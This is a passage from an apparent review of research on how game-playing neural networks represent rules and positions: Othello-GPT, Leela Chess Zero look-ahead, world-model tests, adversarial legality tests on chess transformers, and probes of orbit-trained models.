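For 75.2% of the patterns, or about 779, Lin and colleagues found a neuron in layers 4 to 6 that scored above 0.99. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 raised the share to 90.6%, which still left nearly 100 patterns without a matching neuron. Several neurons might detect those patterns together, or the network might not detect them at all.

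To see whether the neurons affect the output, the researchers switched them off. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the matching move by 1.5% on average and changed the probabilities of other moves by only 0.03%. In layer 7, it raised the probability of the matching move by 15%. Lin and colleagues suspect that the last layer evens out the probabilities, because every legal move is equally likely in random games.

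Other neurons respond mainly to the move number. The move number can help predict legal moves even without the position, since corners and edges are rarely playable early in a game. Intermediate layers also gave higher scores to illegal moves next to occupied squares than to other illegal moves. A legal move must be next to an occupied square, but not all such moves are legal, so this looks like another partial rule.

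Lin and colleagues described their work as an interim report and could not rule out that the network also has a single compact algorithm. They had checked the mechanism for empty squares on only 50 games. They also worried that Othello-GPT, with 25 million weights, is much too large for its task, so it has room for rules that a smaller network would have to combine.

### Describing neurons with decision trees

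Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search for such rules. For each neuron they trained a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict the neuron's activation. The questions could cover the state of each square, the latest move and the discs it flipped, with at most four questions in a row. In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

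When the researchers replaced these neurons with the outputs of their trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the neurons, or fixing them at their average activation, made its predictions much worse, especially in layers 5 and 6. The trees therefore capture much of what these neurons contribute.

A finer test gave weaker results. For each square, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns that could make a move there legal, one on a diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons whose trees matched one pattern, then tested positions containing only one of the two patterns. If the trees were right, the move should lose probability mainly in positions where the targeted pattern made it legal. The table gives the results for the 48 squares outside the middle 4 × 4.

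| Effect of switching the neurons off | Move legal through the targeted pattern | Move legal through the other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% of cases |

The effect is clearly specific to the pattern, but the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability in about two thirds of the targeted cases. Singh and colleagues infer that the network has other ways of finding these moves.

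Single neurons may also be the wrong unit of analysis. More than half of the neurons in layer 5 had no accurate tree. Some may follow rules with more than four conditions, and others may work only in groups. Singh and colleagues point to work by Jim Maar that found "flip" circuits, which carry changes of ownership from one move to the next across the board and do not follow local rules. A good description of when a neuron is active can also mislead about what it does. Of the four neurons whose activity best matched a flip on G2, two wrote the square's new owner into the running total and the other two did something else.

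Othello-GPT seems to represent the board that these mechanisms produce in only one linear form. Singh and colleagues trained a probe on layer 5 that was right 99.4% of the time. They then removed the directions it used from the activations and trained a new probe, which was right only 33% of the time, no better than guessing among three states. So Othello-GPT may compute the board piecemeal, even though the result is a single board.

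### Many local checks can be one algorithm

A large collection of local checks may also be a correct algorithm that performs all its steps at once. The rule for legal moves fits in a sentence. An empty square s is a legal move if, for some direction d and some number n from 1 to 6,

s + d, …, s + nd hold opposing discs and s + (n + 1)d holds one of the player's own

An ordinary program would loop through the directions and lengths. A machine that has to test them all at once needs separate parts for the different combinations, and someone examining those parts would see 1,036 separate patterns, even though a short definition generates them all.

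On this view, the important question is whether a short description generates the whole collection. Similarly, theorists who study circuits call a family of circuits uniform if one program can produce the right circuit for every input size. Without that requirement, the circuits for different sizes could have nothing in common.

The network's architecture also rules out some step-by-step procedures. Beckmann and Queloz explain that an attention head can read only what the network has computed about earlier moves by the head's own layer. To work out exactly which discs move 20 flips, a step-by-step procedure needs the board after move 19. Othello-GPT mostly completes that board around layer 5, so the heads in layers 1 and 2 can't use it when they process move 20. The network has to start from partial information about the board, and rules that are probably right may be close to the best it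 can do.

This reply works better for legal moves than for the board. The pattern neurons look like an exact rule written out case by case. But the A4 rule ignores the colours of the discs and is sometimes wrong. The limit on layers may explain why the network relies on such rules, but they still aren't cases of an exact rule.

There is some evidence that the network's representation of the board is regular. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that using a separate probe for every square ignores the distinction between squares and colours, and reports that the probes' directions share a common structure. Beckmann and Queloz plotted the directions in two dimensions and found that neighbouring squares lay close together, in a rough grid. They caution that the probing method may have produced some of this pattern. Even if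 the representation is regular, the network could still compute it using irregular rules.

Several tests could help to separate the two readings.

- If a short description generates the rules, a rule for one line should have counterparts for equivalent lines elsewhere, including lines that rarely occur in training. A collection built up from frequent cases would have gaps in the rare ones.
- An exact rule should be as reliable on rare patterns as on common ones.
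- Researchers could build a replacement network from a short description and check whether it reproduces the original's mistakes as well as its correct moves. Lin and colleagues planned to rebuild Othello-GPT by hand from the rules they found, and the trees of Singh and colleagues are a partial step towards this.

Cao and colleagues found that the total probability Othello-GPT assigns to illegal moves grows as the game goes on, reaching 7.1% at move 58. Approximate rules would explain this if their errors add up over a long game. But an exact rule followed by an imprecise conversion into probabilities might produce a similar figure. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to know whether the errors cluster on patterns that no neuron detects.

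### Look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero receives the position directly, as AlphaZero does, so researchers have asked instead whether it works out future moves in a single pass or only recognises features of good moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a version with 15 layers and 109 million weights. This network keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, and it scores a move using only the final activations of the squares the piece moves from and to.

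The researchers began with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess and discarded those that a weaker Leela network could solve, because these might not require look-ahead. They also kept only puzzles that the main network solved, so they knew which future moves to look for. This left about 22,500 puzzles. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The rook move is the third, counting both sides' moves.

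The first line of evidence comes from changing the activations of single squares. For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They ran Leela on both versions and copied the activations of one square from the changed version into the original. They measured the effect in log odds,

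log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability of the correct move. At layer 10, replacing the activations of the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. Apart from the squares of the first move and the changed piece, the most important other square in each puzzle had an average effect of 0.55, which would take the move from 50% to 37%. So the square of a move that nobody has played yet matters a great deal for the choice of the current move.

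Next, Jenner and colleagues looked for the route this information takes. One attention head in layer 12 often carries it from the landing square of the third move to that of the first. The head has 4,096 links between pairs of squares. Cutting only the link between these two squares lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and had a much larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 together. Other heads follow the moves of particular pieces, including 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, the researchers stopped the heads for the right piece from carrying information out of its future square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases, while doing the same to heads for other pieces had little effect.

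Finally, a simple probe predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. This shows that the information can be read from the network, and the other experiments show that the network uses it.

Jenner and colleagues do not fully explain the network's algorithm, and they chose positions in which look-ahead was likely. In 83% of their puzzles the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the original collection. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles. They also followed only one line of play, so their results don't show that the network compares alternatives.

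*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to longer lines. A probe could also predict the fifth and seventh moves, although its accuracy for the seventh was low and only somewhat better than on a random network. The head in layer 12 also carries information back from these later moves. Its behavior depends more on the pattern of squares, such as a capture on the square just reached, than on how far ahead the pattern occurs. This suggests that the network can reuse the same mechanism at different distances.

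Cruz then took 609 puzzles in which the network gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. Disturbing the square of the third move in one line often made the network favour the first move of the other, which is evidence that it weighs more than one line. But the head in layer 12 matters most in lines that end in checkmate, and another head is more active in lines that don't. One would also expect such specialisation from a set of learned patterns, and Cruz concedes that the experiments can't definitively separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

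*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* studies every layer of a newer Leela network, approximating each with a larger set of learned features, few of which are active at once. Three chess players rated from 1 to 5 how consistently each feature or neuron responded to the same kind of situation. Neurons averaged 2.05 and the features that replaced them averaged 4.15, which is further evidence that neurons can be the wrong unit of analysis.

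The study found the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves. The two sets shared 7% of their features on average, and less than 2% in positions where the network rated one move clearly higher. The network therefore seems to evaluate different moves along largely separate paths.

In one position from the study, White can checkmate immediately by capturing on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and gave a higher probability to a pawn capture. Removing White's own pawn on g2, which plays no part in the checkmate, raised the probability of the queen move to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn on the board but switching off a feature that detects it raised the probability to 90.6%. The network had the information needed to choose checkmate, but information about defence outweighed it.

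### Correct moves that disappear before the output

Sandmann and colleagues found thousands of cases in which the Leela network studied by Jenner and colleagues seems to compute the right move and then plays another. They used a method called the logit lens to read a choice of move from every layer. The method skips the contributions of all later layers and passes the activations to the part of the network that normally produces the output. Because Leela rescales its activations after each step, they kept the rescaling and set the later layers' contributions to zero.

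The resulting players get stronger with depth, as their ratings in a tournament show.

| Layer read | Input | 5 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 14 (full network) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 351 | 993 | 1082 | 1356 | 1670 | 2268 |

In one mate-in-two puzzle, the earliest readings favoured queen moves and then captures. The top move was a check by layer 9 and a quiet rook move at layer 12. Only the full network ranked the winning knight sacrifice first.

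In other puzzles, a middle layer ranks the right move first but the full network does not. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Checking many layers makes it more likely that one of them ranks the right move first by luck, so they assembled a stricter collection. They applied the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, and also required the full network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 puzzles.

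In the general set of 10,000 puzzles, 57% of the forgotten ones involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones. In the stricter collection, 87.3% of the puzzles involve a sacrifice, and more than three quarters of the correct moves give check. In 68.3% of cases, the network replaces the correct move with a quiet one, which neither captures nor gives check. Nearly half of the winning lines end in checkmate.

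In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's estimated chance of winning was higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. This estimate and the choice of move depend on mostly the same layers, so the same weights can support a better judgement than the chosen move shows.

Sandmann and colleagues then repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. The square of the third move again had an unusually large effect, and a probe predicted that move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Cutting the same link in layer 12 lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. In one example, the correct move's probability fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. The look-ahead was therefore still contributing to a move the network did not choose.

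The researchers cut the link in puzzles where look-ahead was detectable and the correct move still ranked first just before the last layer. The move lost first place in 29.9% of these puzzles. In the rest, other links or simpler cues kept it there.

### How a preference for safety can win

To find out what displaces the correct moves, Sandmann and colleagues measured which kinds of move each layer favours. They used Stockfish 8's scores for concepts such as king safety and threats. If π(m) is the probability a layer gives to move m, and Δc(m) is the change in the score that the move causes, the layer's preference for the concept is

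Σ π(m) Δc(m)

For instance, if a layer gives 70% to a move that improves king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that reduces it by 10, its preference for king safety is 14 − 3 = 11. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats.

The researchers then pushed the activations in a direction that reduced this emphasis on the opponent's threats. They calculated the direction from ordinary positions, not from the puzzles. The change, applied at layer 13, recovered 71.7% of the puzzles in the stricter collection. On the general set, it raised the share of solved puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. Pushing in random directions helped far less.

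The result is good evidence that a preference for safe moves contributes to the failures. It is less clear that the change only restores solutions the network had already computed, because the changed network also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Most puzzles reward aggressive play, so a general shift towards attack would help with these as well as the forgotten ones. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know exactly how the weights implement the preference, and that they tested its effects in only one network, although they found forgotten puzzles in several.

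Leela's policy learns to imitate the results of search, not to solve puzzles, so its training might have been at fault. To check, the researchers ran the search used in training on the forgotten puzzles. On average, 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move. If these positions had appeared in training, the network's targets would have strongly favoured the solution. The network more likely learned a preference that works in ordinary games and applied it to positions where it fails.

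A simplified calculation shows how an algorithm can work and still lose. Suppose look-ahead adds 3 to the score of a sacrifice, and other parts of the network add 4 to the score of a quiet move. If these are the only moves, the usual conversion of scores into probabilities gives the sacrifice

e³ / (e³ + e⁴) ≈ 0.27

and the network plays the quiet move. Without look-ahead, the sacrifice would have a probability of about 0.02. An experiment would correctly find that look-ahead has a large effect on the output, but it would be wrong to conclude that look-ahead determines the move.

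A network can contain an algorithm and still output something other than the algorithm's result, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the algorithm is missing. To predict the output, a researcher who has found the algorithm also has to know what else contributes to the output and how strongly.

### Real mechanisms alongside shortcuts

Beckmann and Queloz offer a general account of language models that fits these results well. They think understanding means grasping connections, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding that a network's mechanisms might support.

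- Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of one thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge pattern does.
- State-of-the-world understanding connects facts and keeps track of changes. Their example is Othello-GPT's board.
- Principled understanding replaces many separate facts with a compact procedure, such as the method for modular addition.

They call the combination of such mechanisms, memorised answers and shallow rules a "motley mix". These run side by side, with little central control over which prevails.

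The examples come from language models as well as games. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the sum at about 92, others work out its final digits, and together they give 95. In logic problems, researchers have found a circuit that follows the form of an argument correctly, but other mechanisms, which respond to the argument's content, override it. This makes the model less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are implausible, such as "All vegetations are institutions".

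Beckmann and Queloz also cite an experiment in which Merullo and colleagues removed weights that mattered only for particular inputs. The model became worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but largely kept its ability to reason logically. This suggests that memorised material and procedures used across many inputs depend partly on different weights.

They conclude that people can't tell from a model's success on a wide range of tasks whether it relies on a few unifying principles or many shallow rules, and so have less reason to trust it. They note that people also use shortcuts, but can override them and look for a simpler explanation. The forgotten puzzles support the first part of this argument, because no one could tell from a rating or a puzzle score that the solution was present in the activations.

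The contrast between understanding and shortcuts is less clear inside these networks. Othello-GPT builds a single representation of the board using rules that are sometimes wrong, yet the pattern neurons that use this board can be both local and exact. In Leela, most of the puzzles that an earlier layer solves but the full network gets wrong are lost in the last layer, though including that layer also raises the network's rating from 1670 to 2268. Its preference for safety may be good judgement in most positions but a mistake in those that call for a sacrifice.

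## Stress tests with legal but unusual games

Rules that are right nearly all the time, like some of those in Othello-GPT, can produce legal moves throughout most ordinary games. To expose them, researchers look for legal move sequences where a correct model of the game and an almost correct one would give different outputs. These tests mostly use only a network's inputs and outputs, so researchers don't have to find the right neurons or directions.

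### How a high rate of legal moves can mislead

The simplest test counts how often a network's top-ranked move is legal. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) proposed chess as a setting for such tests.

A network can do well on this test without keeping track of anything. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, give the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. Suppose a network ignores the game and always gives each column a probability of 1/7. If the grid has 1,000 rows, each column can hold any number of discs from 0 to 1,000, and the share of positions with no full column is

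(1000/1001)⁷ ≈ 0.993

Every move the network might choose is legal in more than 99% of positions, although it has no information about how many discs any column holds.

Longer continuations reveal the problem. Suppose a smaller game has two columns, A and B, that hold three discs each. The history "A, A" leaves two discs in column A, and "A, B" leaves one disc in each column. Both columns are still open in either case, so the same next moves are legal. But playing A twice more is legal only after "A, B", because after "A, A" column A would need room for four discs.

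### The state-equivalence test

Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into a test with two requirements.

- Two histories that lead to the same position must allow the same continuations. "A, B" and "B, A" are such a pair.
- If two histories lead to different positions, some continuation must be legal after one and illegal after the other, and the network must treat it that way.

The test counts a continuation as accepted if the network gives every move in it a probability above a threshold, usually 1%. For the first requirement, called compression, the researchers take a pair of histories, sample continuations that the network accepts after one, and check whether it also accepts them after the other. The pair scores 0 if the network rejects any of them and 1 otherwise.

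For the second requirement, called distinction, they list the shortest continuations that distinguish two positions. In the small game, six continuations are legal after "A, B" but not after "A, A". Each has one A and up to two Bs in any order, followed by a final A. Recall is the share of these that the network accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. A network that always gives both columns a probability of ½ accepts all six after both histories, so its recall is 0. The test needs both parts because this network still gets a perfect compression score by treating all histories alike.

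### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied the test to transformers trained on taxi routes. They took the start and end points of real New York taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence listed the origin, the destination and directions such as "north" or "east". They trained one network on shortest paths, another on shortest paths with simulated traffic, and a third on random walks.

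The first network found the true shortest path for 97% of new origin-destination pairs. The table shows its other results and those of the other two networks as percentages.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection decoded by a probe | Compression | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100 | 91 | 10 | 20 |
| Shortest paths with traffic | 100 | 92 | 5 | 24 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 50 | 100 |

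The figures for legal turns are rounded, and no network was perfect. The network trained on random walks scored 100% for compression when the researchers looked only one turn ahead, but 50% when they looked further ahead.

To see what map the routes implied, the researchers drew the known intersections and added streets, using real ones wherever they could, until each of 6,400 generated routes became possible. The map for the third network still included streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. Random errors alone don't explain this, because a map built from correct routes with errors added at the same rate was much closer to the real one.

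They also simulated detours by replacing some of each network's turns with other legal turns. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path network fell from 99% to 69%, and with a 10% chance it fell to 8%. This network had trained only on efficient routes, so detours put it in unfamiliar situations. The random-walk network still produced valid routes 97% of the time when half its turns were replaced, although it had failed the compression test for half the states. A network can therefore fail that test and still be robust in practice.

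### Othello networks trained on random and human games

The Othello network that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained on random games scored 0.98 for compression and 1.00 for distinction recall, while the one they trained on championship games scored 0.00 and 0.27.

The threshold may account for part of the second network's low scores. Good players avoid bad moves, so a network trained on their games may give a legal but bad move a probability below 1%, which the test counts as rejecting the move. This would lower recall even if the network represented the board perfectly. The threshold explains the low compression score less well, because the best move, like the set of legal moves, depends on the position rather than on how the players reached it. But a pair of move sequences that reach the same position can still fail the compression test if a single move has a probability of 1.1% after one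 sequence and 0.9% after the other.

The detour results don't depend on the threshold. When each move had a 1% chance of being replaced, the championship network completed only 66% of games legally. At that rate, a 60-move game has about a 45% chance of containing at least one detour, so the network failed to legally complete most of the games that had one. When the chance was 50% per move, the network trained on random games still completed 99% of games legally.

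Researchers found many local and sometimes mistaken rules in that same network. So a network can score almost perfectly on the state-equivalence test without having one general procedure for updating the board.

These comparisons can't show whether models learn the rules better from random games than from human ones, because the amount of data differed as well as the kind. The random collection was more than a hundred times the size of the championship one, and the random taxi routes also outnumbered the others.

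### Testing how a network learns something new

A network might have learned the right states even if its original task doesn't reveal them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests how networks generalize from new information. An ordinary probe reads a network's activations, but the paper's inductive-bias probe trains the network itself further on a small new task.

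The simplest case is a marker on a line of five positions. It can move left, move right or stay. The marker starts at position 1, so the histories "right" and "right, right, left" both take it to position 2.

1. The researchers take a network already trained to predict legal moves and assign each position a random label, 0 or 1.
2. They train the network further on 100 histories with the labels of their final positions.
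3. They ask the network to label new histories.
4. They repeat this with 100 sets of labels and compare the network's answers for pairs of histories.

A network that relies on the position should give the same label to histories that end in the same position. Across many sets of labels, it should also often give different labels to histories that end in different positions. Each property is scored so that 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A transformer whose top-ranked moves on the line were always legal scored 0.48 on the first property and 0.68 on the second.

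### Planets without gravity

The best-known application of the method concerns planets. Johannes Kepler described their orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force proportional to

m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999.

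They then trained it further to output the force on each planet in our solar system, using 1% of the true values. They scaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which removed the effect of the masses. The network predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly. A simple method that was given the true masses, positions and velocities did well with the same amount of data.

In a larger experiment with thousands of solar systems, the researchers used a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers. They ran it on the network's force predictions for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them correct. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't involve distance. When they used the simple method's predictions instead, the program found Newton's law every time.

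The evidence shows that the network's knowledge of orbits helped it little in learning about forces. The five formulas don't show that it holds five laws of gravity, since a formula search will return a formula for any set of poor predictions.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, trace part of the failure to the form of the data. The network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 tokens, with nothing to show which tokens stood for neighbouring places. Even after training, a linear readout of position from the tokens had an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a blurred cloud. Without accurate positions, the network can't compute distances reliably. In small experiments with waves, Liu and colleagues found that the error in this internal map grew in proportion to

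V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of tokens and D the amount of data. Doubling the number of tokens therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data for an equally good map.

They next trained networks on plain numerical coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors would not build up. They varied how many past positions the network received. Two are enough for Newton's method, because

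next position ≈ 2 × current − previous + (time step)² × acceleration

Consider a planet on a circle of radius 1, with a time step of 0.2 and units in which gravity has strength 1. Its previous position might be (0.980, −0.199) and its current one (1, 0). The acceleration, towards the sun, is (−1, 0). The formula gives the next position as (2 − 0.980 − 0.04, 0.199) = (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

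For networks given two past positions, a linear probe recovered the force from the activations with an R² of about 0.999 and the measurements of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.9. With 100 past positions, the R² was 0.998 for the ellipse and about 0.9 for the force. The networks with the longer history also predicted orbits more accurately.

In these simulations the sun's pull has a fixed strength, so the force depends only on the planet's current position, which is part of the input. A probe's success is therefore weaker evidence that the network predicts by computing forces. But the results suggest that the network in the original experiment may have failed the test for Newton's model because it had learned Kepler's. The simulated planets in that experiment didn't attract one another, so ellipses fully described their orbits and Kepler's model was correct for the training task.

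### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues also applied the inductive-bias probe to five kinds of network trained on Othello. The networks' top-ranked moves were legal at least 99% of the time, but their scores on the probe were much lower. The transformer scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike and 0.62 for treating different boards differently. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict Othello moves did not improve either score.

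Different boards can have the same legal moves, and the researchers suspected that the networks were grouping boards this way. To check, they split the pairs of different boards by whether their legal moves matched. The transformer's second score was 0.46 for pairs that matched and 0.63 for pairs that didn't, and all five networks showed the same pattern. In another experiment, they trained a network to output the whole board. When it output a wrong board, that board often still had exactly the right legal moves.

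These results are consistent with a network that computes only as much of the board as it needs, but the comparison does not rule out a network that represents each square accurately. Boards with the same legal moves are probably also more alike square by square, and such a network may give similar boards similar labels.

Other results from the same study show that training to predict moves did leave the transformer with useful information about the board. When networks were then trained to report which colour had more discs, the transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. Learning the random labels in the main test is a less natural task, because the labels have nothing to do with the contents of the board.

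### Soundness, and an opponent that looks for errors

The tests described so far sample histories at random or make simple changes to them. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, built opponents that search for a chess network's mistakes. They ask whether a network is sound, meaning that it never produces an illegal continuation after any legal sequence. Let W(s) be the set of legal continuations of a sequence s, and m(s) the one the network chooses. The network is sound if

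m(s) ∈ W(s)

for every legal sequence s that has a legal continuation. Soundness doesn't require the network to find every legal move. It also avoids the 1% threshold, because only the chosen move matters. One counterexample disproves it, but no number of successful games can prove it.

Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 networks with 86 million parameters each, using six collections of games and four training methods. Two of the methods are enough to show the main results. One trained the network to predict the move played, and the other trained it to give all legal moves equal probability. The remaining two methods added a board probe trained together with the network.

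The opponent plays White and makes only legal moves. Before each move, it tries every legal option and checks what the network would do next. If the network's most probable illegal reply has a probability of 2% after one option and 30% after another, the opponent chooses the second. A variant adds up the probabilities of the illegal replies instead. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 games in which this variant caused an error, with each game starting from a ten-move opening from the training data.

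| Training games | Legal moves (trained on move played) | Games with an error | Legal moves (trained on all legal moves) | Games with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.34 | 100.0 | 95.39 | 100.0 |
| 2 million random | 99.14 | 99.9 | 98.62 | 99.9 |
| 10 million random | 99.86 | 99.4 | 99.85 | 96.7 |
| 500,000 high-quality | 96.40 | 100.0 | 96.71 | 100.0 |
| 8 million by Stockfish | 99.77 | 64.4 | 99.91 | 98.5 |
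| 16 million from Lichess | 99.85 | 48.1 | 99.98 | 95.1 |

None of the 24 networks was sound. A further 24 with a different transformer design, LLaMA, were not sound either.

Part of the difference in the table comes from comparing a rate per move with a rate per game. One side makes about 35 moves in an average Lichess game. If 99.85% of moves are legal and errors are independent, about 5% of games of that length will contain at least one illegal move. The opponent raised this to 48%, so most of the difference comes from its choice of moves.

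The network can output a marker for the end of the game as well as moves, and Balogh and Jelasity count the marker as an error if the game isn't over. Against the network trained to predict moves in 10 million random games, the first version of the opponent caused a false ending in 50% of games and an illegal move in 45%. In most other cases, illegal moves were much more common than false endings.

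### Data, game length and unfamiliar openings

More training data helped, though often only by delaying the error. When networks trained to predict moves in random games played the first version of the opponent, those trained on 500,000 games lasted an average of 21 moves after the opening, and those trained on 10 million lasted 52. Networks trained on 500,000 games, whether random or high-quality, failed every time against the stronger variant. This supports the suspicion that the amount of data explains much of the earlier difference between human and random games.

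More surprisingly, many networks became very unreliable just after move 150. The researchers had removed all longer games from the training data. Errors after move 150 explain much of the 95% in the last row of the table. Even against an opponent that moved at random, the same network made an error in 91% of games, but these games lasted an average of 132 moves after the opening.

Balogh and Jelasity infer that the networks don't use an abstract board that is independent of the length of the game. But the networks' design may partly explain their sudden failures. These transformers learn separate weights for each place in a sequence, and the weights for later places had never been trained. The LLaMA networks, which encode places differently, sometimes kept making legal moves beyond move 150. The sudden failures are therefore weaker evidence about what the networks represent in games of ordinary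 length.

The Lichess network trained to predict the move played seemed the most reliable. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that it did well because its sensible moves kept the game close to positions it had seen in training. To test this, they started games with random legal moves by both sides. The table gives the percentage of games against the first version of the opponent that contained an error.

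| Opening | Opponent that moves at random | Opponent that looks for errors |
|---|---|---|
| From the training data | 11 | about 38 |
| 20 random moves | 24 | 67 |
| 40 random moves | 36 | 79 |
| 60 random moves | 50 | 86 |

The rules don't change after a strange opening, so a network that applied them exactly would not show this rise. The results still don't show that this network is worse than those trained on random games, because the best random-game network with the same training method made errors in 97% of games against the same opponent, even with openings from its own training data.

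### Board probes and the choice of move

Balogh and Jelasity also tested whether the board that a probe reads from a network affects the network's moves. They built an opponent that chooses moves to make the probe's board as wrong as possible. It misled the probe, but the Lichess network made an illegal move in only about 6% of games against it, fewer than against an opponent that moved at random. Only 19% of the illegal moves that this opponent caused would have been legal on the probe's board, so a misread board can't explain most of them.

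They then compared two directions in the activations, the one in which a small change would most increase the error of the move prediction and the one in which it would most increase the error of the probe. The average cosine distance between them was 0.97 to 1.00 for all 24 networks, where 0 means the directions are the same and 1 means they are at right angles. So, on average, a small change that harms the probe's reading has almost no effect on the prediction.

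Training the probe together with the network gave a similar result. It raised the probe's accuracy on the Lichess network from 97% to nearly 100%, but the share of legal moves stayed at about 99.8%.

These findings seem to contradict those of Karvonen, whose edits to a chess network's internal board changed its moves, although both studies used the same collection of Lichess games. This is probably because they looked at different stages of the computation. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read the final layer, whereas the edits to Othello-GPT began in earlier layers, where the network could still use the altered board to work out its moves. After the final layer, the network only computes one weighted sum for each token. The sum for the square a4 uses the same weights whichever piece is moving, so it can't check whether that piece has a clear path. A network that depends heavily on its board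 would have to use it earlier. Balogh and Jelasity's experiments show that the board information left in the final layer has little effect on the next move, but they don't rule out that the network used a board earlier.

### Networks that are given the position

Illegal moves can come from losing track of the position or from applying the rules wrongly. Balogh and Jelasity sorted the errors by type. Moving a piece that isn't there, or one that belongs to the opponent, clearly points to the first cause. But the most common errors included moving a piece that was blocked or had to stay where it was, and these could have either cause.

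A network that receives the position directly doesn't have to reconstruct it. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter network of this kind to choose Stockfish's best move. They removed all training positions that can arise only when a pawn reaches the far side and becomes another piece, such as those with three white queens. They then tested the network on those positions and on other unusual ones.

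| Positions | Legal moves (%) | Stockfish's first choice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100.0 | 56.3 |
| Too many pieces of one kind | 97.2 | 30.5 |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5 | 22.7 |
| Up to 4 rooks and 15 knights for White | 90.2 | 2.0 |

The network nearly always moved legally even in positions unlike any in its training data, although its moves there were much weaker. This suggests that much of the trouble in Balogh and Jelasity's networks comes from tracking the board. But Mészáros and colleagues didn't choose positions to provoke errors, and their network learned from over 500 million positions. It might move legally much less often in positions found by a search like Balogh and Jelasity's.

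### The comparison with people

Many competent chess players have made illegal moves, and the official laws of chess include penalties for them, so a single illegal move doesn't prove that a player doesn't know the rules. A network that receives only a list of moves is like a person playing blindfold, which is much harder than playing with a board in view. Balogh and Jelasity didn't test people, so we don't know how a blindfold player would do against the same opponent. People also find unusual positions harder to remember, so even the effect of strange openings may not be unique to networks.

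This reply shows that soundness is too strict a standard for knowing the rules. But the rate of legal moves is still a poor measure of reliability, since a network that plays legal moves 99.85% of the time can still fail in half its games against an opponent that looks for errors. The reply also doesn't explain why failures rise suddenly at the length of the longest training games, a length that has no connection with the rules of chess. And people can check a move against the board before they play it. Balogh and Jelasity's jointly trained networks had a nearly perfect board available in their final layer, but their method of choosing moves doesn't include that check.

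## Superhuman Go programs that lose to simple strategies

KataGo is a Go program trained by self-play, much as AlphaZero was. With enough search it is far stronger than any human player, but it loses to a strategy that fails against most amateurs. The chess networks that made illegal moves had to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, and they chose each move without looking ahead. KataGo's network receives the board as input, and the program uses tree search to examine possible moves before it plays one.

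### Groups, liberties and life

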